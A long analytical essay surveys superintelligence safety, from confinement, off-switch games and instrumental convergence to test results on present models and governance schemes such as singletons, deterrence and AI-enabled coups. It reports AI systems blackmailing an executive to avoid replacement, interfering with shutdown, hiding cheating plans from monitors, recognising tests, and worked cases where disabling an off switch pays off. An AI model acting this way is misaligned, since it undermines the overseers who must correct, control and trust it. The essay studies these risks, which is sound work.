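The defensive technologies Buterin favors include protection against disease, cyberattacks and misinformation. Cleaner indoor air is a good example because it works against many germs, including ones nobody has identified, and air filters are very hard to use as weapons. If each infected person would otherwise infect an average of 1.8 others, halving transmission lowers this to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If each would infect three, halving transmission leaves 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing unless people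 also use vaccines or other precautions.

Few technologies help only attack or only defence. Scientists developing a better vaccine may need to learn how a virus escapes immunity, which would also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Bostrom considered a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country got it first. Deciding which countries are responsible brings back the political disagreements that defensive technology was supposed to reduce.

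The same tool can also favour different sides at different times, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. If each side finds 10%, attackers have nine usable flaws. If better tools raise the share to 50%, they have 25, but at 90% they have nine again, and at 99% they have only one.

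Stronger AI could make software less safe for some years before making it much safer. The risk also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the better tools. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If defenders find and fix 90% of them and attackers independently find 50%, attackers can exploit about five. If the percentages are reversed, they can exploit about 45. Giving defenders a new model before anyone else is differential technological development on a small scale. It works only if defenders have time to fix the flaws they find and users install the fixes.

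Even very good defences may not be enough when a single failure is fatal. At the 99% level, there is still a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw remains. That risk may be acceptable for a shop's website but not for a weapon's controls. A superintelligence might also find a kind of attack that nobody had prepared for, so secure software and clean air would protect people better against human attackers and moderately capable machines than against a superintelligence.

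Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready if superintelligence arrives within a few years. As a fallback, *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. A reduction that long would give people time to repair a lot of software and clean the air in many buildings, but not to raise a generation of more intelligent children or to map a human brain at anything like the present rate.

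## Making a superintelligence confined, obedient or well disposed

If outside defences fail, people's safety depends on what the machine's makers let it access, which rules it follows and what goals it has.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines to arrive soon and threaten humanity's position. Vinge describes Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) as arguing that people could still use such machines safely by constraining them with physical barriers or rules and examining their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", but he thought neither barriers nor rules would work.

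### Physical confinement

Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you. Ten years of your thinking would take about five minutes of their time. He has little doubt that within a few years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

The argument assumes that the prisoner thinks much faster than its masters, who could slow it down because they own the computer. Speed also helps less when information is scarce. If a master takes a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years of its own time for the reply, and a century spent thinking about people it has barely met may not teach it much. This is less reassuring for language models, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. A machine that thought better than people,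 not just faster, which Vinge called strong superhumanity, might not need extra speed.

The argument also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. A person would, but whether a machine would depends on its goals.

Finally, the masters can hardly avoid acting on the machine's advice, since they built it to advise them, but they can check some kinds of advice much better than others. A simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof that no person could have found. Nobody can check an economic policy or a new factory as thoroughly, because its effects depend on the world around it. Confinement is therefore most promising for a machine that only proves theorems, and much less so for one that advises governments.

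Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement, the "leakproof singularity", in which people develop AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. A machine is useful only if it affects us, and even watching it lets information out. The people watching could also choose to release it, perhaps because it promised them cures for diseases and an end to poverty.

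To prevent this, they would also have to stop information from getting in. They couldn't talk to the machine or let it read human texts, and they would have to hide any hint that someone had designed its world. Even then, Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether a confined AI could persuade a human guard to release it. He played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who were confident they would never let it out. He reported that his first two volunteers both released him. Two volunteers are very few, and he kept the conversations private, so others can't judge why he succeeded. Still, the result suggests that a guard's confidence is a poor safeguard.

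Chalmers still recommends keeping early systems in virtual worlds, where people could study them before giving them more access. The host computer would limit how capable these systems could become, which might be an advantage. He adds that if they were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, though their makers could slow that world down while deciding what to do.

Recent experience suggests that even limited systems are hard to confine. The OpenAI models that got past their restrictions in 2026 were far from superintelligent, and one needed only a configuration error to do so. A confined superintelligence may therefore only have to wait for its operators to make a mistake, rather than outwit them as Vinge imagined. Many companies also don't want confinement, because they are paying for systems that can browse the internet and run programs.

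### Built-in rules

The best-known rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Vinge called the idea of such robots a wonderful dream. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

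He added "whatever that means" after "safe wish", and defining a safe wish is a large part of the problem. A rule against harm has to allow surgery and dangerous sports. If the machine must also prevent harm, it might conclude that it should stop people from choosing to take risks.

Vinge's main objection was that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. The first part isn't always true, because making a model more obedient can make it much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of one with 1.3 billion adjustable settings to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

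Other restrictions do slow the work. If a machine takes one second over each step and a person needs a minute to approve it, approving every step makes the work take 61 times as long. If the person approves only one step in a hundred, the work takes 60% longer. The delay is therefore modest as long as someone can tell in advance which steps are dangerous. Whether competitors would accept even that delay depends on the pressure to race and on the law.

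Developers also can't write a rule directly into a trained model, so they can only give it a tendency to follow the rule. They can surround the model with ordinary software that blocks forbidden actions, but that is another form of confinement.

### Goals that would be safe at any power

A machine with good enough goals would need neither barriers nor rules, but Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligence does not necessarily bring such goals with it. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For instance, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to make paperclips.

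Chalmers traces the disagreement back to David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything, and Immanuel Kant, who thought that full rationality includes morality. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. Even a very moral machine might not put humans first, because it might value all conscious life and find better uses for our resources.

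The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals an intelligent machine could have, not which it is likely to have. Developers choose how to train a machine, so its goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals. The thesis implies only that if training gives the machine the wrong goals, developers can't count on its intelligence to correct them.

A mistake could be serious because machines with very different goals can usually achieve more if they keep running, keep their present goals and gain resources. Stephen Omohundro described this in 2008, and Bostrom later called it *instrumental convergence*. Computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats.

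Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 72%. Disabling the switch raises this to 90%, so a machine whose only goal is to complete the task has a reason to do so, even if it has no fear of death.

Now suppose the attempt has a 25% chance of being noticed, in which case people shut the machine down at once. The machine's chance of success if it tries falls to 67.5%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. If it becomes more skilful and the chance of discovery drops to 10%, its chance of success rises to 81% and it does better to disable the switch, even though its goal has not changed.

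Instrumental convergence matters less for modest goals. A machine that has to answer one question within ten seconds gains little from controlling a power station. But people want machines that can run companies and do years of research, and gaining power is useful for both.

A machine that is indifferent to people can still be dangerous. Chalmers argues that if a machine values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, we can't expect humans to survive in the long run. Hanson thinks it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share our values. People do live peacefully among strangers with different aims. Chalmers replies that a machine much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws.

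One candidate for a safe goal is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The machine would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is inside, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that follows the man's extrapolated wish gives him box B. For humanity as a whole, the machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

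A superintelligence that acted on what people would want after much more thought would avoid making today's moral errors permanent. But people's wishes might still not agree, and the result could depend on what they learned first or on how the machine modelled their reflection. Someone would also have to decide whose wishes to include. If the machine concluded that humanity would want something that almost everyone now opposes, nobody could tell whether the conclusion was right or the machine had malfunctioned. Yudkowsky, who proposed the idea, later said it was too complicated for the first AI that anyone tries to build.

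Good goals would also have to last. Chalmers points out that a well-meaning machine might face an emergency in which it has to create a powerful successor before it can get the successor's values right. He suggests giving early machines a strong aversion to creating other machines, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. A machine could also satisfy human values by changing them, but few people would want that.

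### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell and others have tried to avoid having to specify the right goal. Their machine tries to do what a person wants but starts out unsure what that is, so it has a reason to let the person correct it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the best result for the person, who knows whether the action is good.

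Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −1:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working. If it were certain that the action was good, acting and deferring would both be worth 1, so it would gain nothing by deferring.

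Real people make mistakes, though. The table uses the same payoffs and adds a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
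| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In this example the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. That may be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But compared with a superintelligence, all humans might be as unreliable as the toddler, and by the same reasoning it shouldn't defer to us either.

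They also derive a more general formula. Let the robot's belief about the value of an action follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is then:

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person knows something it doesn't, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. If the person's choices had nothing to do with the action's value, *s* would be zero and the robot would have no reason to defer.

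Uncertainty remains central in later work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that the robot can't always trust a person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what the person wants. If the person is less than fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that may not be enough.

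Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding uncertainty to make it defer reduces its value more when it has many actions to choose from.

They also assume that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky's related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is that a machine that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to listen to them. If it started with a wrong idea of how people's behaviour reveals their wishes, it could end up confident but mistaken.

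Nobody yet knows how to train a large model to have this kind of uncertainty. A chatbot's statement that it isn't sure what its user wants doesn't show that it acts on that uncertainty in everything it does. The off-switch game is valuable mainly because it shows that a capable machine need not resist correction.

### Systems without goals of their own

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions whether anyone needs to build a superintelligent agent that would have to be confined. It argues that researchers borrowed an idealised model of human decision-making and wrongly assumed that advanced AI must be a mind pursuing a goal. Drexler proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One might design a bridge, a second test the design and a third estimate the cost, and people would choose what to build. Some services would develop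 new ones, so AI could improve rapidly without any single machine improving itself.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a related proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would be built to understand the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It wouldn't be trained to please users or imitate people, because they think both kinds of training give current models unwanted goals.

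A Scientist AI could help researchers, or it could check other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm. The highest chance allowed would have to be very low. If the limit were one in a million and an agent took a million actions that each fell just below it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did harm.

Both proposals face the objection that users will turn the systems into agents. A company could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to raise its profits and automatically carry out the answer. The answering system would have no goal of its own, but the automated process as a whole would pursue profit, and its plans could include gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The writer Gwern Branwen also argued in 2016 that agents tend to be more useful than tools, because they save people from making every decision and can choose what to learn next.

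So far, the market fits Branwen's argument better than Drexler's. Developers sell some specialised services, but their leading products are general models that work as agents. People might still use a Scientist AI to oversee those agents, as Bengio hopes. It would have to understand what a stronger agent was planning, and customers would have to leave it on even when it blocked something profitable.

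### What present models show

Developers can now test some of these ideas on real systems. In 2025 Anthropic gave sixteen leading models fictional office jobs. In one test, the model received information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. No one had told it to protect itself, so this is some evidence for instrumental convergence. However, the researchers had deliberately left it few other options and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

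Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested how models respond to something close to an off switch. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when instructed to allow it. Google DeepMind researchers then found that models complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. The models may therefore have been overeager to finish their work, which is a less sinister motive but still enough for Omohundro's argument to apply.

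Training can greatly reduce such behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 to reason about principles against deception, and the rate at which it secretly broke rules in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model was also more likely to recognise that someone was testing it, which accounted for part of the improvement.

A model's ability to recognise a test makes every other result harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. These figures are only suggestive, because what a model writes may not show whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, provides stronger evidence. The model misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal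 activity associated with recognising a test.

Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to notice such problems. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing them down. That same year, more than forty researchers from several companies and institutes warned that this way of monitoring AI was fragile. The difficulty testers had in monitoring GPT-6 Astra suggests that the warning was justified.

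Other methods depend less on what a model writes. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internal activity and training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident, but the experiment shows that inspectors need more access than an ordinary customer has.

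### What tests can say about a superintelligence

Tests can show that a fault exists and whether a new training method reduces it, but showing that a fault is absent is much harder. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations like those tested is below about 0.3%. That still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million successful tests.

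Even these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, a measured failure rate of 1% means it fails 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero, however often it would fail in real use.

A superintelligence could actually take control, a situation that no earlier test could include. In the off-switch example, the machine left the switch alone when it had a 25% chance of being caught and disabled it when the chance fell to 10%. Testers who saw only the first case would have concluded that the machine was safe.

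Optimists still think present models provide good evidence. Learning from human writing has given these models a detailed understanding of what people value, which early writers on AI feared would be extremely difficult to achieve. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network and run it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. Most of the worst behaviour occurs in artificial scenarios, and training often reduces it. If capability grows gradually, developers will have a chance to find faults in each generation before the next arrives.

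Pessimists answer that a machine could understand human values without having them, as a con artist understands honesty. Training that punishes the misbehaviour developers can see may produce machines that hide it better, and failure rates in tests would fall whether the machines were misbehaving less or hiding it better. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the methods that work on weak systems to fail on a much stronger one.

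Researchers have begun to test whether people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves. In 2023 OpenAI imitated this situation by training GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the best method produced a model that performed roughly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what GPT-4 could do. The result is encouraging, but the strong model had no reason to deceive the weak one.

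The optimists have the better explanation of why today's models are mostly helpful. They have much less evidence about how a machine will behave when it can tell whether it has real power or is being tested. Recent signs that models recognize tests and hide their reasoning make the pessimists' worry more credible than it was a few years ago. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a lack of reliable evidence, which is a reason for caution but does not show that current techniques will fail on much more capable systems.

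Many developers hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. Such systems can already make progress when a test gives a clear score, such as how often a monitor catches a planted fault, and they could run far more experiments than people can. But no existing test measures whether a machine will stay trustworthy once it no longer needs human approval, which is the central question. People would have to judge an AI's answer to that question by its reasoning, and the AI might have the fault they were trying to find.

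## One controller, several rivals or many

If developers learn to direct a superintelligence, someone will have to hold that power. One authority could control the most capable machines, a few rival states could keep each other in check, or many people and machines could share the power.

Suppose that over a century any government has a 1% chance of letting a rogue builder make a dangerous machine and a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. Under a single world government, those are the risks for the whole world. With ten independent governments, the chance that at least one lets a rogue machine through rises to about 10%, while the chance that all ten become tyrannies falls to one in ten billion. Real governments aren't independent, since a tyrant can conquer its neighbours, but it still takes only one government's failure to let a rogue machine through, whereas tyranny is worldwide only if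 every government fails.

### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and an all-powerful friendly machine as examples, so a singleton doesn't have to be a government. Even a moral code could become one, if its followers favoured each other so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. A singleton could contain many groups with different aims, and might enforce only a few background rules that people barely noticed.

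The main advantage of a single controller is that it can solve problems that separate powers cannot. It could end arms races, prevent a rush to colonise space that would waste most of the resources there, and stop competition from pushing life in directions that nobody wants.

The main danger of a single controller, or singleton, is that it goes bad. When a country adopts a ruinous system today, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. That would preserve examples of other ways to live, though the singleton would still decide which ones to allow.

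He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because people have moved from bands to city-states, nations and international organisations. That trend has not yet produced one authority over everyone.

### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI Nanny described in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) would be a temporary singleton that holds back more advanced AI for a fixed period of at most 200 years. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would also work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand.

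He reasons that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people can't monitor it well enough to prevent disaster. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could safely launch a Singularity. He sets a deadline because he thinks permanent limits on technology are undesirable, although Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

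Critics mostly dispute the claim that a Nanny would be easier to build. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making one safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superintelligence friendly. *First human upload as AI Nanny* also objects that Goertzel's machine would be superintelligent and hard to control, and seeks a simpler, more human alternative.

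Goertzel replies that greed belongs to human psychology, and that Omohundro's argument about machines seeking power applies to machines competing with equals. The second reply is weak, because a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the people who might press it are far less intelligent. Goertzel also had in mind a design with an explicit list of goals, but developers today train their models and can't write goals into them.

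He admits that the Nanny might misunderstand its instructions, including the instruction to stay open-minded about having misunderstood them. It could also misunderstand the 200-year deadline, and by then nobody else would have the power to make it leave.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom (2019) argued that the way out of the vulnerable world is much stronger policing and global governance. If an invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction, in his view, police would have to be able to stop every attacker before they acted.

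Other remedies seem too weak to him. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit such an act whatever the punishment. Halving that number might cut the risk by only 5–10%, because if each could kill a billion people, 4,000 would be as deadly as 8,000.

He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags and can send police or a drone. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

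Even a system that stopped 99.9% of 8,200 would-be attackers would let eight through. If it wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers would still have to check more than two million false alarms every day.

Bostrom says almost nothing about the political dangers in his paper because, he says, people already know them. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection would require. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom offers a reason for these measures, which other reasons could outweigh. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions his premises, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe.

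To prevent superintelligence, inspectors can watch data centres instead of people, unless better algorithms let someone build a superintelligence at home. Even then, the Panopticon wouldn't stop a state from building its own.

### A single project and the people who command it

Governments could also allow only one project to build superintelligence. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits among its members. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

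A single worldwide project would have no competitor to hurry it, and it could gather the best safety and security staff in one place. A national project would be less protected from competition, because it may provoke other countries to start their own. Either project would put a few people in command of the most powerful machines.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to obey them. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.7%. If the plotters can replace those people with copies of one obedient AI, they no longer face that risk of refusal.

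Davidson and his colleagues describe three routes to such a coup:

- A head of state or a company leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- A developer trains a secret loyalty into systems that the army and other institutions later adopt. These systems might pass the loyalty on to the successors they help to build.
- A small group has exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning.

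They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 exercise with a hidden objective suggests that audits can work if auditors have enough access, so a plotter would try to keep auditors away from the model's inner workings and training data. Refusal is difficult in a constitutional crisis, because two sides may each claim to be the lawful government and the AI would have to choose between them.

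### Rivals who can sabotage each other

In the 1998 discussion of his ideas, Vinge imagined two states that each believed the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with ever better technology, and in the last hours of the race both would take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the same spying as a safeguard. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that sees its rival nearing superintelligence has a reason to sabotage the project, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the machine and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Since both sides know this, neither should attempt a dash for superiority.

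Hendrycks and his co-authors call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), and they think the great powers are already in this situation. A state could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with a rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. To keep such attacks from escalating, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree in advance which responses to expect, and build large data centres far from cities.

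The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because either could destroy the other in return. But the two kinds of deterrence work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state dominance |
| When the response comes | Once the attack has begun | Before the machine is finished |
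| What rivals must be able to see | Missile launches and explosions | What a data centre is doing and how close it is to success |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Computers and some months or years of work |

A state that risks only its computers has less reason to hold back than one that risks its cities. The saboteur also has to act on a forecast. Suppose it rates defeat or disaster as a loss of 100, and thinks sabotage has a one-in-five chance of starting a war, which it rates as a loss of 60. The expected loss from sabotage is then 12, so an attack that is sure to stop the project is worthwhile if the project has more than a 12% chance of ending in defeat or disaster. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 24%. Near either threshold, most attacks would hit projects that would not have ended in defeat or disaster.

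Critics focused on these differences. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle both to tell when to attack and to do lasting damage. Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of MIRI thought deterrence could work only if states drew the line well before AI took over AI research, because there might be too little time to respond afterwards.

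Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They proposed deterring fully automated AI research, and argued that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits. A rival also has many ways to learn about a project that employs a large staff and depends on enormous data centres.

The reply about secrecy is fairly convincing for now, but the reply about limits is less so. By Anthropic's own figures, AI has been taking over the company's research month by month, with no obvious point at which a rival should have acted. MAIM may therefore deter a sudden push for superintelligence better than steady progress towards it. It also does little about a small hidden project or two states that both approach superintelligence at the same cautious pace.

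### Machines that inform on each other

Others want to spread power so widely that nobody could dominate. This idea was already present in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), which collected comments from thirteen people. The science-fiction writer David Brin wrote that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people's ability to hold each other to account. The philosopher Max More doubted that a lone superintelligence could quickly transform the world, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines.

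Brin later turned *reciprocal accountability* into a plan for AI. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that people usually picture AI as the property of a few giant institutions, as something that copies itself everywhere, or as a single ruler. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would instead divide AI into distinct individuals of roughly equal strength and reward them for exposing each other's misconduct. The rewards they compete for could include extra memory or processing power. He argues that rival AIs would be fast enough to catch a superhuman cheat, even if people are too slow.

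Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability would keep proof of its identity in a specific piece of hardware, which Brin calls a "Soul Kernel". Customers and other machines could check this proof and refuse to deal with any AI that had none. They could start without a new law, though Brin agrees that competition among AIs needs rules and referees.

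The machines also have to differ from each other, a condition Brin includes in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*. Suppose twenty AIs could join a plot, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they are copies of one model and all decide alike. Today a few companies run enormous numbers of copies of a few models, so the running systems are much less independent than their number suggests.

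Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, still considers reciprocal competition the only method that has ever tamed human predators. That record is a good reason to try it, but in every case the competitors, judges and voters were all human. Two lawyers restrain each other because a court can punish either of them. Superhuman machines might police each other effectively under rules that no longer protected people. Brin wants people to keep a say in what counts as misconduct, but he doesn't define the courts for such machines and admits he doesn't know whether the plan will work.

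### Law between unequals

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson says he would rather rely on law than on shared values. He compares living among vastly superior machines to retiring in a foreign country. You would have few skills to offer there, so you would mainly want the inhabitants to respect your property. If the machines kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

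*Seek Peace, Not Values*, his answer to Chalmers, adds that machines would need to resemble people only enough to keep the peace by the same means, such as trade, contracts and treaties. In the email debate that followed the 1998 comments, Damien Sullivan suggested that companies are already a kind of superhuman intelligence (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but contracts and law let people organise to build one.

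A powerful machine would still be strongly tempted to steal, but the risk of destroying property law could outweigh the temptation. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a machine that ignored this risk would take a person's property if its value to the machine, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded whatever the person would produce with it. Suppose a plot of land is worth $1 million to a machine and would cost $300,000 to seize, while its owner produces only $50,000 with it. Ignoring the risk, the machine gains by taking the land. But if the theft had a 1% chance of destroying the property law that protected $1 billion of the machine's other wealth, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the machine would do better to leave the owner alone.

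This protects people only if the machines can't make an exception for them. For generations before the Civil War, American courts enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property. A commenter on *Prefer Law To Values* also objected that the law would have to prevent anyone from centralising power, arguing that fair markets have existed only where elites couldn't cheat.

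### Losing influence without a rebellion

Companies have always needed people as workers, customers and owners. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. If AI replaces people in enough of the roles they fill, humanity could lose its influence without any machine disobeying its owner.

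Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors that refuse lose business. Wages become a smaller share of national income, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. AI then takes over management and investment, and managers who insist on understanding each decision fall behind those who don't.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. OECD countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal income tax and social insurance contributions, most of which depend on work. A government that funded itself from the profits of AI companies, and used machines as officials and soldiers, would have less to fear from strikes, protests or mutinies. Oil states are a partial precedent, since many tax their people lightly and give them little say in government. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found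 oil.

Culture could drift in the same way. People now write the news, tell stories and shape each other's political views. If AI did most of this, ideas could spread because they suited the machines or held people's attention, even if they made human lives worse. People might come to prefer machines' company and opinions, and object less to giving up control.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies can spend their profits on political influence, governments can remove limits on AI for fear of falling behind other countries, and AI-written media can make both seem reasonable. By the time most people object, they may have little bargaining power left.

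One reply is that people could keep their property after losing their jobs, as Hanson's retirees do. But people can grow richer and still lose influence. Suppose people own half of all wealth, and AI-run organisations that answer to no one own the rest. The organisations reinvest almost everything and grow 20% a year, while people spend more and their wealth grows 15% a year. After a century people would be more than a million times richer, but their share would have fallen from 50% to 1.4%, and they would no longer have a decisive voice. Many people also own very little to begin with.

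Another common reply is that obedient AI would help people notice the danger and prevent it. Everyone could have an adviser better than any lawyer or economist, and voters could demand taxes on machines or reserve certain decisions for people. This is a good answer if everyone can act together. Otherwise, the adviser may correctly tell a company or country that it will lose if it keeps people in charge and its rivals don't. Votes also matter only while the officials and machines that run the state abide by the result.

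### The arrangements compared

The table applies the same four tests to each arrangement, assuming that people can direct superhuman machines at the start.

| Test | One controller | Rivals under deterrence | Dispersed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from a rogue builder | Strong, if the controller can detect every project | Fair against large state projects, weak against small hidden ones | Weak, unless machines reliably expose and stop each other |
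| Protection from tyranny | None if the controller turns bad | Some protection from foreign rule, none from a state's own leaders | Strong while no one gets far ahead |
| Human influence after a century | Depends on what the controller wants | Likely to shrink as states replace people to keep up | Likely to shrink as competitors replace people |
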